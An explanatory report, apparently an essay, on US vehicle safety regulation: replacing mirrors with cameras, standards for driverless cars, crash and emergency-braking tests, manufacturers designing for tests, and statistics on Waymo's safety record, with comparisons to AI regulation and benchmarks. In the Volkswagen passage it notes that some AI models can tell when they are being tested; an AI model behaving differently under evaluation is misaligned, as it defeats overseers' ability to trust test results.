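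*FMCSA seeks input on using cameras in place of truck mirrors* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that FMCSA asked for comments in November 2026 on another request, from Safety Vision. Like the others, it concerns one company's product and would leave the two-mirror rule in place for everybody else. The exemptions also don't change FMVSS 111, which governs what new vehicles manufacturers may sell.

Within the Department of Transportation, FMCSA has found particular camera systems as safe as mirrors, while NHTSA is still studying whether cameras can be. These positions are compatible because an exemption covers one product, used by professional drivers, and expires, while a new standard would cover every car and driver indefinitely. NHTSA therefore has reason to want more evidence. The exemptions could supply some of it if FMCSA collected crash data from the exempted trucks and compared it with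 data from similar trucks that have mirrors.

### Vehicles with no driver to look

A driverless vehicle has no driver to use a mirror, a screen or much other equipment. In 2017 NHTSA began reviewing 81 safety standards to find out which would cause difficulties. The results appeared in four volumes between April 2020 and December 2025, and the last existed as a draft in March 2023.

NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes two common obstacles. Some standards refer to a driver, and others have test procedures that depend on human actions and controls. The researchers looked for what NHTSA calls "technical translations", new wording or tests that keep the same level of safety without assuming a human driver. The final volume, *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Stowe, Kizyma et al., 2025), covers the stability control test,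 which normally needs a steering wheel. For cars without one, the researchers tried specifying the angle of the road wheels or the movement of the steering rack instead. NHTSA took comments on the whole review until February 2026.

NHTSA's equipment proposals this year vary in how much they change. Tyre placards need only new wording, and a car that nobody can drive doesn't need a gear display. Wipers and defrosters are less simple because cameras and other sensors also need a clear view. In NHTSA's own tests, raindrops on a lens were enough to hide the picture. If the agency drops the wiper rule for these cars without requiring clean sensors, it will remove the protection as well as the device.

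Lamps differ again because people outside the car also depend on them. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA proposed allowing blue-green (cyan) lights to show other road users that an automated system is driving. The same proposal would remove manual driving controls that such vehicles do not need. None of these proposals changes what manufacturers must fit until the agency issues a final rule.

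Deleting the mirror requirement would be easy but would leave a gap. FMVSS 111 ensures that a driver can see a car in the next lane before changing lanes. A driverless car has to detect that car with its own sensors, and no federal standard tests whether it does.

### Headlamps

For decades, US rules required sealed-beam headlamps, in which the bulb, reflector and lens form a single unit of standard size. Drivers could buy a replacement almost anywhere, and each one came with a new reflector. But designers had to shape the front of every car around the same few lamps, while European manufacturers could put replaceable bulbs in lamps of any shape. NHTSA did not allow headlamps with replaceable bulbs until 1983.

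Adaptive driving beams faced a similar delay. These headlamps detect other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers. The lighting standard, FMVSS 108, was written for cars that switched between a lower and an upper beam. Toyota petitioned for a change in 2013, Congress ordered one in 2021, and NHTSA issued its rule in February 2022.

Car makers asked NHTSA to reconsider parts of the rule, and it refused in December 2024. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that requirements unique to the United States still make it hard to offer adaptive beams at a reasonable cost. It also wants the brightness limits raised closer to those in the UN rules. Car makers could save money by selling the same lamp everywhere, so their word alone does not show that the stricter American limits are useless. But the dispute shows that a newly legal technology may still not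 reach the market if manufacturers cannot easily pass the accompanying tests.

### The argument over "vestigial" rules

In January 2026 NHTSA invited the public to name other rules that had outlived their use. Its request in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, compared them to wisdom teeth and other vestigial organs. The agency was particularly interested in rules that meet any of four criteria:

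- They require hardware that more effective technology has replaced.
- Their test procedures do not suit new designs, such as cars without manual controls.
- They impose costs without a measurable gain in real-world safety.
- They keep out new safety technology because they are not neutral between technologies.

NHTSA argued that outdated technical requirements make manufacturers "design for a specific test procedure" when they should be designing for the safety objective behind it.

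In its reply, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation listed 21 safety standards and two other regulations under the first criterion alone, which covers outdated hardware. Some of its examples are hard to dispute. A vehicle with a solid wall behind its only row of seats must still have an inside mirror, even though the driver can see only the wall in it. A car without a windscreen must have wipers. The rule on power windows still assumes a key that turns to set positions, which many cars no longer have.

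Other entries on the list of outdated hardware look more like rules that manufacturers dislike. One is the automatic emergency braking standard, which NHTSA issued in 2024 and manufacturers do not yet have to meet. The Alliance also asks NHTSA to reconsider the requirement for a second bonnet latch, arguing that electronic locks may be as safe or safer. That may be true, but the second latch is there in case the first fails, and manufacturers would need to show that an electronic lock fails no more dangerously.

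Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and advocates for consumers, agreed that some standards were out of date but objected to how NHTSA had framed its request. It distinguished updating a standard, which can improve safety, from removing one to save money. The request is based partly on an executive order that directs agencies to identify at least ten rules to repeal for each new one. Consumer Reports feared that this pressure would lead NHTSA to choose which rules to scrutinize based on their cost. It asked NHTSA to support every removal with the same quality of safety analysis that a new rule would need.

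This demand is fair, as the mirror case shows. NHTSA could update FMVSS 111 by allowing cameras and setting minimum requirements for their image quality and for what happens when they fail. If it only deleted the mirror requirement, the standard would no longer guarantee the view that mirrors provide.

Consumer Reports also gave an example of designing for the test. Since 1971, FMVSS 302 has required manufacturers to expose interior materials to an open flame. Fewer than 10% of vehicle fires start from open flames or smoking materials. Most come from mechanical or electrical failures, and those fires grow too large and too fast for flame retardants in the seats to help. Manufacturers add the retardants anyway to pass the test, and a 2024 study found harmful ones in all 101 vehicles it examined. In January 2025 Consumer Reports and its partners petitioned for a smoulder test that manufacturers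 could pass without these chemicals. More than a year later they had received no substantive response.

The flammability rule is already a performance standard and does not require flame retardants or any particular equipment, but its test does not resemble real fires. Replacing equipment mandates with performance standards, as both NHTSA and the car makers recommend, therefore removes only one cause of obsolescence.

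### What makes a rule age

The most obvious reason obsolete equipment remains required is that a rule names a specific device, as with mirrors and sealed-beam headlamps. The regulator can usually fix this by stating the device's purpose and how well a substitute must serve it, though measuring a substitute's performance can take years, as it has with cameras that replace mirrors.

A rule can also tie its test to a particular vehicle design. The reversing-camera requirement dates only from 2014, yet the Alliance already regards parts of it as outdated. It objects, for example, that the test of how quickly the image appears depends on opening doors and starting the car with a key. It suggests that the tester instead select reverse at least six seconds after switching the car on. This change is easy to make and need not weaken the standard.

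The third cause is that a rule requiring equipment assumes someone will use it. Better drafting cannot fix this, because a mirror makes a lane change safer only if a driver checks it and acts on what they see.

### The case for requiring a device

Even so, equipment mandates have advantages that NHTSA's request hardly mentions. They are easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a car has two side mirrors and measure what they show without assessing software. NHTSA has spent years trying to establish whether a screen gives as useful a view as a mirror.

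Mandates can also bring a proven device into every new car within a few years. The reversing-camera rule of 2014 covered new passenger vehicles from the 2018 model year. It required a display showing the driver a specified area behind the car, and most manufacturers responded with video systems, according to *Older Drivers' Use of Rearview Video Systems*, a summary of research for NHTSA. The summary cites evidence that these systems can reduce crash risk, but they work best if drivers look at them.

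Simple hardware also makes cheating difficult. Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test and behave differently during it, whereas a mirror reflects the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. This advantage shrinks once the required device contains software, because a manufacturer could in principle program a camera system to sharpen its picture during a test.

Age alone does not make a rule obsolete, as the life-saving record of the standards from the early 1970s shows. Requiring a specific device makes most sense when the device is known to work, the people who need it will still be there in twenty years, and no better substitute is expected. Seat belts meet all three conditions. Mirrors are known to work, but a driverless car has no driver who needs them.

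### AI rules that name a technique

Some AI rules already specify a technique. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files, alongside labels that people can see or hear. Inspectors can easily check metadata, but a screenshot of a labelled picture does not carry it over. The European Union's AI Act instead requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and leaves the method open as long as it is effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. This wording will outlast any one method, but somebody must still decide how much cropping or compression a mark has to survive, just as somebody must decide what counts as adequate when a regulator replaces "a mirror" with "an adequate view".

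A visible label also works only if a person sees it. If a software agent gathers the material and gives its owner a summary, the owner may never see the label.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. These compute thresholds determine which developers have additional duties, but they are not safety requirements. They share some advantages of an equipment mandate, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins and an auditor can compare it with the hardware used and the time it ran.

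Computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. As hardware gets cheaper, unremarkable models cross the threshold. The AI Act partly addresses these changes by letting the European Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

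Such powers matter more for thresholds than for mirrors because an outdated threshold can go unreported. The mirror rule kept a product off the market, so car makers petitioned for twelve years. Developers will also complain if a threshold is set too low. But if a threshold lets a dangerous model through, the developer has no reason to point this out, and the regulator has to discover it without help.

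## Can tests show that a system will avoid harm?

Regulators usually replace an outdated equipment mandate with a performance standard. Among these standards, they have worked longest with those based on crash tests, which measure how well a car limits injury. Whether a test can also show that a system will avoid harm depends on what connects the test results to situations that weren't tested.

### How a crash test works

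In the main test of FMVSS 208, the standard on protecting occupants, a car runs straight into a rigid barrier at up to 35 mph (56 km/h) with belted dummies in the front seats. Instruments in the dummies record the forces on them. The chest may compress by no more than 63 mm in a dummy the size of an average man and 52 mm in one the size of a small woman. Manufacturers may use any combination of belts, airbags and bodywork to stay within the limits.

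Each number reflects a judgement about real crashes. The speed represents a severe crash that people should survive, the dummies two sizes of body, and the limits a tolerable risk of injury. The standard also includes a crash with unbelted dummies, because some people do not buckle up. In March 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to drop that test or accept alternatives, such as systems that ensure people wear their belts.

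According to Owens, an objective test must also produce the same verdict for anyone with the means to replicate it. This lets the government check a manufacturer's certificate, but it also lets every manufacturer know the test in advance.

### Why a test score might not carry over

A crash test covers one impact, but people rely on its result for many others. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is reasonable because engineers understand the factors that determine the outcome, such as the car's speed and construction. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should therefore withstand one at any lower speed.

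Nobody has a comparable theory for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training fits them to statistical patterns in huge amounts of text, so a model can do well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) by picking up on quirks of the questions, without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A regulator who doesn't know which features of an input matter cannot tell which untested inputs are "milder" than the tested ones. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks will certify unsafe systems.

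Researchers tested whether a model's safety score changes with the way a request is presented. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark which is based on government regulations and company policies and gives models points for refusing. They produced 20 versions of each request, keeping its meaning but changing the formatting or the surrounding instructions, sometimes by only a few characters. They gave every version to 11 models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the score varied by at least five percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20. One model listed suicide methods in response to one version of a request but refused another version.

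Some of that spread is chance, since the best and worst of 20 runs will always differ. But when Stanovsky and colleagues compared pairs of versions, about a quarter of the pairs differed significantly for the typical model, compared with the one in twenty or so expected from chance alone. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the values set in training), so the figures may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

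The contrast with cars is also less sharp than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest. Physics lets us rank crashes by speed, but not as neatly by the occupant's size or the part of the car that is hit. Some early airbags were forceful enough to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a fast crash, but they killed some drivers, including small women in slow crashes they would otherwise have survived.

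Not every generalisation needs a causal theory. A pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without explaining each person's vote, and a tester could likewise sample from the requests that a model will receive. The experiment with 20 versions is a step in this direction, because an average over many wordings is more informative than a score on one, and the spread of scores indicates how reliable that average is. But nobody has a list of future requests to sample from. Some users also deliberately look for wording that gets past the model's refusals, whereas pedestrians do not usually look for blind spots in a car's software.

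Stanovsky and colleagues would replace benchmark approval with two tiers. Low-risk applications would carry warnings. High-risk applications, which they suggest should include autonomous vehicles, would need a human in the loop and audits of their real-world outputs. Taken literally, the human-in-the-loop requirement would rule out driverless taxis, however good their record. That seems too strong, because pre-release tests are not the only possible evidence. The history of two crash-avoidance systems shows how tests and road data can support each other.

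### Electronic stability control

A driver who swerves around an obstacle and back again can send the car into a spin. Electronic stability control detects this by comparing the car's rotation with the driver's steering, and uses the brakes to correct it.

The test in FMVSS 126 recreates the swerve at 80 km/h. The tester first turns the wheel slowly to find the angle that produces a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g, according to a technical memo from the simulation software CarSim. The test uses this angle, called A, to adjust for each car's steering. A machine then turns the wheel one way, swings it back past centre to the other side, holds it there for half a second and straightens it. The machine repeats this with larger and larger angles.

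The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) sets two limits on spinning. The car's rate of rotation must fall to 35% or less of its peak one second after the steering ends, and to 20% or less after 1.75 seconds. A car that barely responded to the wheel would easily meet both limits, so the standard also requires a vehicle of up to 3,500 kg to have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering begins, in runs with steering angles of 5A or more.

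The manoeuvre tests whether the car spins, but not whether it has the opposite fault of continuing straight on when the driver turns. To cover that fault, FMVSS 126 includes an equipment mandate, as the brake standard does. It lists the components and functions that the system must have, and the manufacturer must explain to NHTSA on request how its software limits the fault.

Stability control had large effects on the road. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011) estimates that it could prevent 56% of fatal car rollovers in single-vehicle crashes, and 74% of fatal light-truck rollovers in which the rollover is the first event of the crash. NHTSA compared crashes of the same models before and after they gained the system. As a control, it used crashes that stability control could hardly affect, such as those in which another vehicle hit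 a stationary car. The comparison was not randomised, but other differences between successive versions of a model are unlikely to explain effects this large.

The early evidence on stability control came from cars that went on sale before the standard took effect. NHTSA then set its thresholds at a level of stability associated with the benefits it had seen, and nearly all existing systems could already meet them. The agency used the test to identify cars that behaved like those with a good record, so it did not have to predict safety from the test alone. This was easier because stability control responds only to the car's own motion, which engineers can model well, and does not have to recognise anything on the road.

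### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking must use cameras, radar or both to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost, and software to decide whether a collision is imminent. FMVSS 127 tests both abilities at once. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the rule, requires the car to warn the driver and then avoid touching the target.

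| Test | Car's speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Daylight |
| Slower vehicle ahead, at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Daylight |
| Vehicle ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | Daylight; one version also in darkness |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
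| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking ahead of the car | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

Two more tests check that the car doesn't brake unnecessarily. It must drive at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and at the same speed between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking in either test.

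NHTSA could choose relevant test scenes because crash records show how people die. Its 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, reports 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, about a third of all crashes. It also reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, which is why the standard includes tests in darkness.

The tests still take place on a dry, straight, nearly level road, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and darkness at most 0.2 lux, so a lamp-lit street at night falls between the two. A system that passes at both extremes will probably work there too, but this is an assumption, and headlights or shop windows could cause camera errors that neither test would reveal.

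NHTSA cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that automatic braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50% and that versions able to detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. The studies compared the crashes of cars with and without the system. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS measured the effect on pedestrian crashes in two ways, by counting them per insured vehicle and by comparing them with crashes that the system could not have influenced. The two results agreed closely, which makes the estimate more credible, but people who choose a car with automatic braking may also drive more carefully in ways that the statistics do not capture.

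Cicchino found no sign that pedestrian detection helped on unlit roads at night, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. IIHS then tested pedestrian detection only in daylight, and a good score had not carried over to the conditions in which many pedestrians die. IIHS later added a night test. FMVSS 127 also covers darkness, but its test cars always approach in a straight line, so turning remains untested.

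These studies show that having the system helps, but not that cars with better test scores crash less. Many early systems had to pass only a very easy test, if any, and evidently did more on the road than any test required.

### The dispute over FMVSS 127

With stability control, NHTSA wrote a test that existing systems could pass. FMVSS 127 requires more than most cars do now, so its benefits are a forecast. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries each year, at a cost of about $354 million. It expected most cars to need only better software. As evidence that this was feasible, it noted that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided contact at speeds above those in its existing tests.

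Car makers object most to the no-contact requirement. Under hard braking at 0.9 g, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 28 metres from 80 km/h. The system must therefore start braking at least 1.3 seconds before the expected impact at 80 km/h, compared with 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h. By then the driver may already be planning to steer around the obstacle. Car makers argue that a car that brakes this early will surprise its driver, sometimes brake for no reason and risk being hit from behind.

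This has some merit, because the standard checks for failures to stop far more thoroughly than for needless stops. By my count, the published test tables include 20 combinations of movement, lighting and driver braking for a car that fails to stop, but only two scenes for a car that stops needlessly. A manufacturer under pressure to pass therefore has reason to make its system quick to brake. AIR-Bench is even more lopsided, because a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would get full marks.

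NHTSA rejected most of the objections in November 2024. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records only small changes, such as clearer rules for the warning signals and a correction to the test with the hidden pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule in January 2025. The case was put on hold in February 2025 and was still on hold when *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described manufacturers as in limbo.

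On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its head said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable, so it may change the requirements as well as the date.

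Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). It found the decision confounding when the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is not entirely fair, because driverless taxis carry sensors that would make an ordinary car considerably more expensive. A better criticism is that NHTSA proposed to delay everything. Its original 2023 proposal gave manufacturers an extra year only for the harder pedestrian tests in darkness, and it could have limited the new delay to the difficult parts too.

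### Designing for the test

In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This "small overlap" crash largely misses the main structures that absorb energy and can push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet. Many models did badly at first, but manufacturers then strengthened their cars, and top ratings became common.

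In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, "good", in a driver's-side crash test and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have rated "good" again. The Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have rated "acceptable", the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". In the RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's. Some manufacturers had reinforced only the side that IIHS tested. IIHS began rating the passenger's side the following year.

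Nobody broke a rule, and drivers gained protection, but buyers could reasonably have assumed that a "good" rating applied to both front seats. The case also complicates the argument of Stanovsky and colleagues. The physics of a crash is the same on both sides, yet the test result did not carry over to the passenger side because manufacturers had designed their cars with the test in mind.

Volkswagen went much further with its diesel cars. Their software detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving it reduced the controls, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The small-overlap cars were the same on the road as in the laboratory, but Volkswagen's were tested in a mode that owners rarely used. Some AI models can also tell when someone is testing them.

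An undemanding test can leave out the conditions in which most deaths happen. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the twenty manufacturers that eventually joined the 2016 agreement to make automatic braking standard have met all of its targets. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. But most deaths happen at higher speeds, as NHTSA pointed out when it explained why the agreement could not replace a standard.

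### Making a test harder to game

One remedy is to leave the exact test conditions open. FMVSS 127 lets NHTSA choose any speed within each range, so a manufacturer cannot tune its system to 40 and 60 km/h and ignore 50. The manufacturer has to be confident about the whole range, which takes more testing and a larger margin. This method works only for variations that the regulator thought of, and the pedestrian tests do not vary the weather or the shape of the road.

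Keeping the whole test secret would go further, but it is hard to combine with self-certification, because a manufacturer cannot honestly declare that its car meets a requirement it has not seen. US courts have also insisted on objective criteria. Rating organisations and authorities that approve products before sale have more freedom to do this. With AI models, secrecy also prevents developers from training on the test questions. But outsiders cannot check the quality of secret questions, and if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to read the questions during the first test.

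A third approach is to keep changing the test. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) describes how IIHS has revised its frontal crash tests as manufacturers learned to pass the old ones and as new features brought new problems. In 2024, IIHS replaced its original automatic braking test with a higher-speed one that adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets, and manufacturers responded with better systems. The drawbacks are that ratings from different years are not comparable and manufacturers have to redesign cars that were good enough the year before. A legal standard cannot change this quickly, since each revision needs its own rulemaking.

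IIHS can do this because it is independent of the car makers. It is funded by insurers, who save money when cars crash less. Frazier, a legal scholar, wants a similar body for AI but expects that leading AI companies could outbid it for experts and that it would have no obvious source of funds. He suggests funding it through future insurers of AI, a trust financed by the largest companies, or the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The trust would need strong safeguards because the companies would be paying for their own examiner.

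Testing products in ordinary use is the most direct defence against software that detects laboratory tests. University researchers helped expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road with portable equipment. Road tests are less exact than laboratory tests because traffic, hills and weather vary. When the European Union added an on-road emissions test in 2017, it at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Testers can measure exhaust on any journey, but they cannot send real children into the road to see whether a car brakes. On-road checks of crash avoidance therefore mostly involve counting incidents over many millions of miles.

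### What a pass establishes

When a device that limits injury passes a crash test, the result supports a fairly broad conclusion. The tester can choose a crash near the severe end of the range and use physics to infer how the device will perform in many milder ones. Regulators can list the cases this leaves out, such as a crash on the other side of the car or a smaller occupant, and add tests for them, as they did with smaller dummies after the airbag deaths.

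For a narrow avoidance function such as automatic braking, a pass shows only that the system works in a set of scenes that resemble common crashes. This evidence is more convincing when road data exist for similar systems. The driver also limits the damage if the system misses something. FMVSS 127 relies on the driver in this way. If dirt on a sensor leaves the system unable to meet the standard, the car only has to warn the driver.

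The crossing-pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127 do not suit automated driving systems. From four seconds before the expected impact, the tester holds the car at a set speed on a straight course until it warns or brakes. An automated system, however, chooses its own speed and position, and a careful one might have slowed down before reaching parked cars because a child could be behind them. The test starts too late to capture that decision, which may matter more than the braking.

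Testers could stage longer scenes and let the system drive. But two systems would then reach the crucial moment at different speeds and distances, so it would be harder to say they had taken the same test. Such tests are still worth running, mainly for what a failure would reveal. A driverless car that hits a child-sized dummy in clear daylight is not ready for the road, but stopping shows only that it can handle that scene.

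For a general-purpose AI model, even choosing which scenarios to test is difficult. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, could use decades of crash records to decide that rear-end collisions and pedestrians in the dark should be tested. Nobody has comparable records of the harm that chatbots and software agents cause, so a developer can pass every test on a list without anyone knowing how much of the danger the list covers.

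## How much evidence does a safety record need?

A regulator who counts the harm a system causes in real use does not have to choose which scenarios to test, because they arise on their own. But the worst harms are rare, so a driverless car, for example, has to cover an enormous distance before an absence of deaths is good evidence that it is safe.

### Miles without a death

Suppose deaths occur independently of each other at a constant rate of r per mile. If we divide n miles into m short stretches, the chance of a death in any one stretch is about rn/m, so the chance of completing all of them without a death is about (1 − rn/m)^m. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches exp(−rn).

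A car with a rate of r deaths per mile has a probability of exp(−rn) of driving n miles without a death. If a car drives far enough without a death that this probability falls to 5%, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below r. Solving exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the car needs to drive about 3/r miles without a death.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The death rate on US roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

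The required mileage depends on the death rate for human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, within a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. The 2022 rate lowers the requirement to 224 million miles. British roads are safer, with one death per 192 million miles, so the same proof would take 575 million miles there. Injury crashes are much more common. Human drivers have about 1.49 per million miles on ordinary streets in the US cities where driverless taxis operate, so 2 million miles without one would be enough.

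ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions fall short even though nothing has broken, uses the same formula to decide how far a test fleet must drive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out two conditions. The route has to cover the hazards that matter, so 275 million miles on quiet, dry roads would prove little about safety in rain. The tester also can't keep driving after a failure until the average looks better, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A tester who wants to allow for one death has to plan in advance to drive about 435 million miles.

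### Why a modest improvement takes longer to show

The 275 million miles apply only to a car with no deaths. A car as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without one. A car would need to be about 13 times as safe to have an 80% chance. A car that is moderately safer than people will therefore have some deaths on its record, and to show that it is safer, the record must contain fewer deaths than luck could explain.

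A count typically varies by chance by about its square root. If human drivers would cause 25 deaths over some distance, a car that is 20% safer would cause about 20, but counts near 25 commonly vary by 5 through chance alone. The difference only becomes clear when the counts are much larger.

| What the record should show | Miles needed, counting deaths | Miles needed, counting injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
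| No worse than human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million | 2 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if the true rate is 80% lower | 580 million | 4.2 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if the true rate is 50% lower | 1.8 billion | 13 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 13 billion | 95 million |

These figures assume 95% confidence and human rates of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 1.49 injury crashes per million miles. The last three rows also assume an 80% chance of proving the claim about the car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) likewise notes, for a real fleet, that less mileage is needed when events are more frequent or the difference in rates is larger. Regulators will therefore have enough evidence to judge injury rates long before they can judge death rates.

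### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and is the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a detailed comparison. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. Its figures imply 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths against an expected 58, a 95% reduction, and about 183 crashes with any injury against an expected 1,024, an 82% reduction. The 95% intervals for these reductions, allowing only for chance in Waymo's own counts, are roughly 85–99% and 79–85%.

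Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons. Their latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures use the same methods.

The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research institute. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To allow for this, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They kept 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymos without a driver.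 They estimated that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60–75%.

| Crash type | Waymo: injury crashes, actual and expected | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crash rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 183 and 1,024 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Intersection, or side impact at an angle | 15 and 404 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe and similar | 12 and 68 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
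| Front-to-rear | 88 and 169 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| Single vehicle | 2 and 72 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 7 and 93 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 9 and 65 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 8 and 43 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The two columns measure different things, but both show large reductions in the common types of crash. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, though the interval for that figure just includes no difference. The independent study had too few crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists to draw conclusions about them. Waymo's longer record gives much clearer results for these groups.

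The size of the improvement depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues count the whole urban area. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on both benchmarks, by 76% in the independent figures and 90% in the company's. But a system with a smaller advantage could look worse than human drivers on one benchmark and better on the other, so a regulator should fix the benchmark before seeing the results.

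Empty cars also affect the comparison, because nobody inside can be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes from every company that reports to NHTSA and found that about half of the vehicles in driverless crashes had no one aboard. Among the crashes Jang compared for severity, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless vehicles, the driverless figure was 44%, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This gives good reason to think that empty vehicles account for only a small part of Waymo's overall advantage.

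There is much less evidence about other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in 2023, but could not calculate a rate without comparable mileage. They want the government to require every operator to report its miles. Jang compared the mix of crash types, a method that doesn't need mileage but can't show how often vehicles crash, and found that automated vehicles were seldom the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes.

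### What the record can say about deaths

Driverless Waymos had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would average 1.1 over 50 million miles. A fleet of average human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of driving that distance without a fatal crash.

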